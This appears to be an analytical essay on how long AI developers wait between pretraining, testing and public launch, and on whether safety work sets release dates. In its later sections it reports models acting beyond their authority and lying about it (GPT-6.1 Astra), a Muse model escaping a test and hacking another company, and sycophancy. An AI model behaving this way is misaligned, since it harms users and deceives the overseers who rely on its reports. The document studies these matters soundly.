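Most dates for outside evaluators come from miclchen's list, which covers only evaluators whose access times are public, so someone else may have had a model earlier. The July date for Astra comes from *GPT 6*, a web page that collects news about OpenAI's models. It quotes a report that Astra was already in testing while officials were trying to finish their model-testing framework "by a self-imposed deadline this weekend", which was Saturday 1 August. Astra's last cell is vague because OpenAI promised most customers access only "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI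 says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Only three rows have an entry in the pretraining column, and GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 are the best pair to compare because they come from the same company. In late March 2026, Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" in a few weeks (relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*). OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 about a month later, on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

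Pretraining may have ended some time before Altman wrote the memo, so the interval was at least a month. To match GPT-4's interval, GPT-5.5's pretraining would have had to end by about 9 October 2025, more than five months before the memo. That is hard to believe, so GPT-5.5's interval was almost certainly shorter.

If anything, the time between outside evaluators' first access to a model and its launch grew a little between 2024 and 2026, though three launches each from OpenAI and Anthropic are too few to show a trend. At OpenAI, it was 9 days for o1-preview, 28 for GPT-5 and 21 for GPT-5.5. At Anthropic, it was 7 days for Sonnet 4.5, 11 for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-4o's red-teamers started about ten weeks before launch, but they worked on early snapshots while OpenAI was still training the model.

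Internal use is even harder to compare. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it publicly. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its partners did, but Anthropic never released that model to the public, so the two periods end with different events. Broader descriptions are too vague to show even a fall from seven months to one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes companies using new models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses the same phrase for the usual delay between training and announcement.

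### Claude 3.5 Sonnet: two months or nine?

In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". He meant Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which puts the training between January and April 2024. Anthropic had released two models under that name, in June and October 2024.

| Training ended | Wait until the June version | Wait until the October version |
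|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 5 months | 9 months |
| April 2024 | 2 months | 6 months |

The sentence is therefore consistent with any interval from about two months to about nine. Anthropic was more than three times as fast as OpenAI had been with GPT-4 if the interval was about two months, but slower if it was about nine.

Amodei probably meant the June version. Elsewhere in the essay he says Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "released 15 months later than the original GPT-4", and 15 months after March 2023 is June 2024. That puts two to five months between training and release. Willison noticed that the model gives April 2024 as its training data cut-off, which suggests the interval was closer to two months, since Anthropic couldn't have trained it on April's data in January. But a model can be wrong about its own cut-off, and some of the later data could have come from post-training.

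It also isn't clear what Amodei meant by "training". If he meant pretraining, the figures are comparable with GPT-4's seven months. If he included post-training, they leave out much of the work done during those seven months, and the comparable figure would be longer. He was arguing that DeepSeek had only matched American models that were 7 to 10 months older, not documenting a launch schedule, so a rough date was enough.

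### Reports of shorter testing

The most detailed account of shortened testing is a 2024 Washington Post article about GPT-4o. According to the Post, OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI was using its new Preparedness Framework on a major model for the first time, and the testers fitted the evaluations into one week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who spoke to the Post anonymously.

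OpenAI disputed the conclusion but confirmed that the tests were done in a week. A member of its preparedness team said that this had been enough time to complete them, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had prepared by doing dry runs a few weeks beforehand and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to study the results. In April the team had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

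The preparation makes the single week look less reckless. It also shows how a developer can shorten the final tests by doing more work in advance. The fallback plan would have protected the public from a dangerous final version, as long as one week was enough to recognise it, and it would also have protected the launch date. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

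Less than a year later, on 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to assess its models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recounts that testers had six months for GPT-4 and found dangerous capabilities two months in. A person testing o3, which OpenAI was about to launch, called the new schedule "a recipe for disaster".

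Some of the criticism was about what OpenAI tested. OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models given extra training, for instance in biology, to see whether they became more dangerous, but the Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, weaker models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company wasn't keeping that commitment. Another former employee objected that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints instead of the released version (Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes both).

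OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said there was no agreed standard for tests that involve extra training, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

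Comparing GPT-4's six months with the few days for later models exaggerates the change. The six months included repeated rounds of training as well as testing. The few days seem to be the time that particular testers had with a particular version. METR had o3 for at least 15 days, so not every evaluator was as rushed as those who spoke to the Financial Times.

But the discovery two months into testing GPT-4 is a good argument against relying on short tests. In 2022 the testers were still working out what to look for. With today's tools they might have found the same problem in an afternoon, though they would still need time to find problems that nobody has written a test for.

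### Four changes that look alike

A developer can launch models more often, test them for less time, launch sooner after pretraining, or release more updates built on a model it has already pretrained. People often treat any one of these as proof of the others.

Suppose a developer finishes pretraining a new model every January and launches it 26 weeks later, in July. It then starts releasing an update every two months between the July launches, by giving the same pretrained model more reinforcement learning. Each update comes out three weeks after its extra training ends.

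| | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Launches per year | 1 | 6 |
| Time between launches | 12 months | 2 months |
| Final tests before the July launch | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Wait for each new pretrained model | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |

The public now sees a launch every two months, but each new pretrained model still launches half a year after pretraining ends and gets the same tests as before. Of the six launches, one came 26 weeks after pretraining, and the other five each came three weeks after a much smaller round of training. Averaging these different waits gives (26 + 5 × 3) / 6, or about seven weeks, which could be misread as the developer cutting its wait by almost three quarters.

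DeepSeek did something similar in public, using one pretraining run for two important models. It released V3, which was essentially a pretrained model, around the end of 2024. Within about a month it had released R1, which added a stage of reinforcement learning to V3. Amodei thought R1 was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed.

OpenAI probably reuses pretrained models too. *GPT 6* quotes its president, Greg Brockman, who in April 2026 described GPT-5.5 as "a new base, as a new pre-train". The remark would have been odd if every version since GPT-5 had also had a new base, though it doesn't show which versions shared a base.

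A developer can also launch more often without reusing anything, by working on several models at once. In the long run, the average number of models waiting to launch is

N = λW

where λ is the number of launches per year and W is the average wait in years. A developer that pretrains one model a year and takes six months to launch it has half a model waiting, on average. If it pretrains four a year and still takes six months over each, it has two waiting at any time and launches one every three months. It needs more staff and chips, but no model reaches the public any sooner after pretraining.

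OpenAI's work on GPT-5.2 overlapped with its launch of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. OpenAI had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months" before launching it on 11 December, and selected customers had been trying it for several weeks, according to Fortune (2025). The gap between the two launches was therefore shorter than the time GPT-5.2 took to make.

Shorter testing doesn't necessarily bring a launch forward, because other work may still be unfinished. A developer could also test for longer than before and still launch sooner if its post-training had become faster. The accounts of GPT-4o and o3 are therefore evidence about testing, but provide little evidence about the total time from pretraining to launch.

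### Why the wait may have shortened

Competition is the most commonly cited cause. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a Redwood Research blog post, Buck and Anders argue that companies now release models fairly soon after training and evaluation because their rivals are so close. They doubt that OpenAI could still keep a leading model to itself for seven months.

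They also give o1 as an earlier example of a longer wait, because OpenAI kept it secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when the project known as "Q*" already existed. That date refers to the research behind o1, not the end of its pretraining, so the ten months aren't comparable with GPT-4's seven.

Developers do face competitive pressure to launch quickly. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. A closed developer that added six months to its wait could find that a free open-weight model had caught up by launch day. The delay might also slow open models, because their developers probably train them partly on the outputs of closed ones, as Buck and Anders note. It would have less effect on a closed competitor that does its own research.

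It is harder to show that competition set any particular date. GPT-5.5 came out a week after Anthropic's latest model, but with this many launches, some will fall that close together by chance. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 during a "code red", an internal push to improve ChatGPT. An executive told Fortune that the push had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for launching that week. Her explanation is plausible, since OpenAI had been building the model for months, but it is also the one a company would prefer to give.

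Automated tests can explain why final testing takes less time, as OpenAI told the Financial Times. They can also speed up post-training because staff learn sooner whether a new version is better. But GPT-4's testing overlapped with months of training, so automation alone couldn't have removed most of the interval before GPT-4's launch.

Reusable safeguards save time in the same limited way, because a developer can keep its collection of attacks but has to train each new model to resist them. OpenAI strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch from February 2026, and it built Astra's on the improvements it had made for GPT-5.6. It could also rerun every jailbreak it had found in earlier rounds of testing, but it still had to train Astra itself to refuse more reliably. On OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

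Smaller updates best explain frequent launches, because the developer already knows how to serve the model and most earlier test results are still informative. Such reuse can't explain a shorter wait for a new pretrained model, so GPT-5.5 is a useful comparison with GPT-4. If Brockman's description of GPT-5.5 is right, OpenAI released a new base model much faster than it had with GPT-4.

### The holds of 2026

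In the same year, several models took longer to reach the public because of safety or government concerns. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and on 1 September OpenAI said it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks. If staff were testing Astra by late July, it launched at least five weeks later. GPT-5.5 came out about a month after the memo about its pretraining, but nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra's pretraining ended, so the two intervals can't be compared.

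AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* criticises the holds on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6, along with the export controls on Fable 5. Those controls cut off access to a model that was already public, so they didn't lengthen the wait before launch. The post's main argument is that delaying a public release can be harmful if the company keeps using the model itself. Long before any customer saw it, a misaligned model could do its damage by helping to build its successor. Meanwhile, the public and outside researchers would fall further behind what the company had. The post tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows its development and internal use.

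The paper concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a public model also helps rivals do AI research. Those concessions matter most for models like Mythos Preview, whose partners used the time to fix software flaws. The argument against delay is stronger for a model that mainly speeds up its developer's research, because delaying its release does little to protect the public.

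The wait could grow again for commercial reasons. Buck and Anders expect a company with a secure lead to feel less pressure to release its best model, especially if that model is speeding up the company's research. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models internal and only a fifth expected a public release. One predicted that companies would train a large base model, keep it to themselves, and distil it into cheaper models to sell. The cheaper models might reach customers within weeks of finishing their own training, but a table of launch dates would omit the large one.

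## Whether safety work sets the launch date

When a company says it delayed a model for safety, it may also have been waiting for chips, or the safety work may have finished before everything else did. Five questions help identify the cases in which safety work set the launch date.

1. **Was the other work ready?** A model that still needs chips or post-training can't launch yet, whatever the safety team is doing.
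2. **Did a planned date move?** A date set before the problem came up shows when the company would otherwise have launched.
3. **Did the wait end when the safety task ended?** If the company launches as soon as testers finish, it was probably waiting for them. A long gap afterwards suggests another cause.
4. **Did the delay cost the company something?** A company that had to wait anyway loses nothing by calling the wait a safety measure.
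5. **Can anyone outside check?** Most answers to the other questions come from the company, which has an interest in them.

No known case gets a clear yes on all five questions, so the evidence in each case needs a grade. The evidence is strong if safety concerns stopped or moved a planned release and there is evidence of this besides the company's later account. It is mixed if safety was a real reason but another cause could explain the same wait, if the company was not waiting for any safety task, or if the account can't be checked. It is weak if safety work may not have delayed the launch at all.

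### Claude in summer 2022

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in summer 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. It chose not to release Claude then because it did not want to speed up the race between developers. The company said in March 2023 that it had used the model for safety research instead, and had begun deploying it once the gap between Claude and other public models was smaller. Claude launched on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

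Anthropic probably did have a model to withhold. In April 2022 it had published a paper on a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with human feedback. But the company had never sold a product or announced a launch date, so it's unclear how soon it could have offered a model to the public.

Anthropic stopped waiting after ChatGPT set off the race that the company had been trying not to start, because there was then much less reason to keep Claude private. It had delayed the launch for safety's sake, but it wasn't waiting for any safety work to be finished. The delay probably put Anthropic at a large disadvantage, because ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot, but nobody can know whether a little-known company would have had the same success with Claude a few months earlier.

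### Two short delays in 2025

Anthropic reportedly delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week in February 2025 to test further whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The model launched on 24 February. If the report is right, this is a clear example of safety work setting the launch date, since the model was about to launch and did so once the extra testing was over. The delay was short but not trivial in a month when xAI released Grok 3 on the 17th and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on the 27th.

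The weakness is that Anthropic never published the original date, so the public can't tell from the launch whether the company spent that week on safety work or on something else, such as fixing a billing system.

On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was postponing an open-weight model planned for the following week to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He gave no new date. He said OpenAI couldn't take the weights back after releasing them, which had also been a reason for caution with GPT-2. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks late.

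With the release, OpenAI published tests in which its staff trained the larger version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI judged that even after this training, the model fell short of its High threshold. The Financial Times had reported in April that OpenAI was running such tests only on older, weaker models. These tests need extra training runs, so they could plausibly have taken much of the three weeks. Outsiders can repeat them because anyone can download the weights.

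There are reasons to doubt that safety work caused the delay. Altman had already postponed the model once, in June, because of what he called an unexpected research result. On the day of the July announcement, Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, which might have made OpenAI want to improve its own. OpenAI also lost no sales by waiting, since the model was free. But the company publicly postponed a launch that was only days away, and three weeks later it published the kind of safety tests it had said it needed. The delay is therefore among the best public evidence that safety work can set a launch date.

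### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release after internal tests found that the model was more deceptive and more often acted beyond its authority. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

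This delay looks less like publicity than most safety delays do, because a newspaper broke the story. It was probably expensive too, since Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 six days before the newspaper's report and Google announced Argon two days after it.

It's less clear whether everything else was ready. OpenAI had been short of computing capacity earlier that month, though a new version of a model it already served might not have needed many more chips. OpenAI also shelved the release, so there is no launch date to compare with the end of the safety work.

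A company that cared only about sales might also have stopped the launch after seeing these test results, because a customer who asks an agent to tidy a folder doesn't want it to change their employer's passwords and then lie about it. As with GPT-4o's sycophancy, the fault made the model both less safe and less useful. Still, testers found a serious problem and a planned launch didn't happen.

Less information is available about Meta's Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta had reason for concern, since KTVU lists an incident, dated 5 August, in which a Muse model reached the internet during a misconfigured test and hacked another company. The table leaves Muse out because Zuckerberg's statement doesn't answer most of the five questions.

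| Model | Other work ready? | Planned date moved? | Wait ended with the safety task? | Cost | Outside check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No, for much of the wait | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Little | Weak |
| Claude, 2022 | Unknown | No known date | No | Probably large | Little | Mixed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apparently | Reportedly, by almost a week | Reportedly | Small | Very little | Mixed |
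| OpenAI's open-weight model | Apparently | Yes, by about three weeks | Apparently | Small | Public postponement, repeatable tests | Strong |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | Unclear | No known date | Probably, in the last weeks | Part of a lead | Some, on the cyber risk | Mixed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | No public date | Unclear | Unclear | Little | Mixed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Yes, reportedly | Release shelved | Probably large | Press report | Strong |

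In both strong cases, the company had apparently allowed time for testing and then found that it needed more time or that the results were bad. The failed test in the earlier hypothetical schedule delayed the launch in the same way. With GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI reportedly set the date first and fitted the tests into the week it had left.

### Anthropic's four measures

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Some coverage conflated them, although they hold up different things.

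| Measure | What has to wait | Length | Effect on a public launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on general release | New frontier models | Until filters for misuse improve | Delays it directly |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one model by staff | Not given | May delay it |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to make later ones more capable | 14 days | None |
| Pretraining delay | A model that Anthropic has not begun to pretrain | At least six weeks | Probably delays a later launch |

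Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says Anthropic delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times both say the six-week delay was to pretraining for the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Lotz and Reuters are right, and the passage Johnson quotes about the release hold doesn't mention six weeks.

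In that passage, Amodei writes that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. If it happened as he describes, safeguards were delaying models that Anthropic otherwise wanted to sell, as they seem to have delayed Fable 5 just before June. But he names neither the models nor their original dates. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* notes that Anthropic had announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The hold may have started after that or covered only more capable models, so the evidence is mixed at best.

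Anthropic also limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This does not have to delay a launch, since the company could finish other work in the meantime. But Anthropic learned of Mythos Preview's worst behaviour through weeks of staff use. If it wants a similar period of staff use before launching a new model, each week of restricted use could delay the launch.

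The pretraining delay is the best documented of the four but the furthest from any launch. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is also improving its reinforcement learning tasks and checking major changes to its algorithms for safety before training with them. Smaller research projects continue.

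The next model may launch less than six weeks late, because some of this work would otherwise have come after pretraining. It may also launch more than six weeks late, because many of the first staff to move came from the teams that train and run models, and Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January.

### A speed limit of 60 to 90 days

Anthropic calls its 14-day waiting period an experiment. During those two weeks, staff can still use the new model for safety and security research once the company judges it safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The rule doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the model on the first day.

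Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of about 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, and to let the responsible agency extend it. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. If a company needs b days to build each generation of models, can't start until the last one is available for research, and must then wait w days, the number of generations per year is

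G = 365 / (b + w)

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

At roughly today's speeds, a 14-day wait makes little difference. If AI systems could build a successor in ten days, the same wait would cut the pace by more than half, and a 90-day wait would cut it by 90%. Even if building took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. The formula overstates the effect at today's speeds, because researchers can keep working with the older model while they wait.

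A legally required wait of 60 days would also give evaluators about 43 weekdays, more than twice the 20 that the EU's code recommends for most evaluations. But they could use that time before launch only if the company also held the model back from customers, which this part of the proposal doesn't require.

Another part could delay launches directly. Amodei wants an agency to be able to block the training or deployment of a model that doesn't meet the safety and security standards for its level of ability. According to Johnson, he told readers that he prefers this to limits on computing power for AI research because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A company that met the standards early wouldn't have to wait. He wants the law to put safeguards on the critical path, whether or not the company would have done so itself.

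### The case for doubting the company

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a programmer who uses Anthropic's models, makes the sceptical case in detail. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run start. Anthropic itself decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed and which research counts as safety research rather than capability research. Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone will check the 14-day rule or record which jobs used the new model.

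This last problem is serious even if everyone at Anthropic is honest. A researcher who uses the new model to find out why a training method makes models deceptive may also discover how to make that method work better. People could reasonably disagree about whether to call this safety research or the start of work on the next model.

Sales and releases continued in the meantime, so customers could easily have missed the slowdown. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the company's shares began trading on 19 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also notes that new models kept coming out.

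Sceptics also suspect that warnings of danger work as advertising. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also tells investors that the model is very powerful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slower pace. A leading company can benefit from a slowdown that preserves its lead.

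Tech Trenches adds that each of Anthropic's public warnings this year has come close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits that it can't prove anyone timed them. The pattern is weak evidence of deliberate timing. Between 1 September and 30 November, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, published its share prospectus and listed on the stock market. 80 of the 91 days in that period were within 11 days of at least one of these events, so Amodei would probably have landed near one even if he had chosen his dates at random.

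The continued sales don't refute Anthropic's account either, because the company said only that it had delayed some models. A company can finish the safeguards for one model and start selling that model while it is still working on safeguards for another.

### What a false claim would cost

The best reply to the sceptics is that Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay to investors before Amodei wrote about it. In its prospectus, which became public on 26 October, the company said it had put off pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month. Lying to investors in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and penalties. For this reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

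A prospectus is also an unlikely place for Anthropic to invent a delay to make itself look responsible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the document as a whole played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

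A warning that safety work *could* slow the company down is very weak evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't later complain that nobody warned them. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The statement that safety work had already delayed a particular training run is much stronger evidence, because it would be false if no such delay had happened.

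The prospectus also supports less than Amodei claims in his essay. In press accounts of the filing, Anthropic gave the theft of model weights as its reason for the delay. Amodei adds better alignment as a second reason. Protecting weights keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and hostile governments, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, which any business would want to do. The disclosure covers only pretraining, so the public has only Amodei's word for the hold on general release, which matters more for launch dates.

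The other reply is that delaying a launch would be an expensive way to get publicity, because a company in a close race loses revenue and some of its lead while it waits. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would use up almost half of its lead. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would have raised revenue by 10%, launching it six weeks late would cost roughly $775 million. The 10% is an assumption, and some of that revenue would be delayed rather than lost.

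The company's share price is very weak evidence of what the delay cost it. The shares were up by 7% or 8% on the morning of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay.

Embedded evaluators could settle some of this with little effort by confirming when a training run was due to start, when it did start, and which projects used a new model during its first 14 days. They would need access to the right records, but companies wouldn't have to publish trade secrets. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that companies haven't given evaluators all the employee-like access they promised.

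### Which delays the public hears about

Even if every claim that safety work delayed a launch were true, counting these claims would overstate how often safety work sets the date, because companies would rather be known for caution than for running out of chips. Suppose that developers delay 40 launches, ten because of safety work and 30 because of capacity or unfinished products. If they publicly explain 80% of the safety delays but only 20% of the others, the public hears about eight safety delays and six others. Safety work then accounts for 57% of the delays the public hears about, but only 25% of all delays.

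These numbers are invented. Companies sometimes admit to shortages, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, but they may hide safety delays, especially when the reason is embarrassing. OpenAI had little to gain from telling customers that its next flagship was more deceptive, and the public might never have learned of it without the Wall Street Journal. A company that finds such a fault before announcing a date can fix the model and launch a month later without explaining why.

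Leaks distort the picture in the other direction. Safety researchers have more reason to call a journalist when they think the company rushed a test than when they had plenty of time. This may be why there are vivid accounts of rushed testing at OpenAI but hardly any of ordinary months when testers had enough time.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on launches that nobody argues about. Most of the models in the table were included because someone claimed that safety had delayed them. A fair estimate would cover every launch in a given year, including those that arrived on schedule after routine tests, and identify the last task each company finished before launch. GovAI could do something similar for Europe because the American launch date showed when a model was ready. A model's first launch anywhere has no earlier date to compare it with unless the company publishes one.
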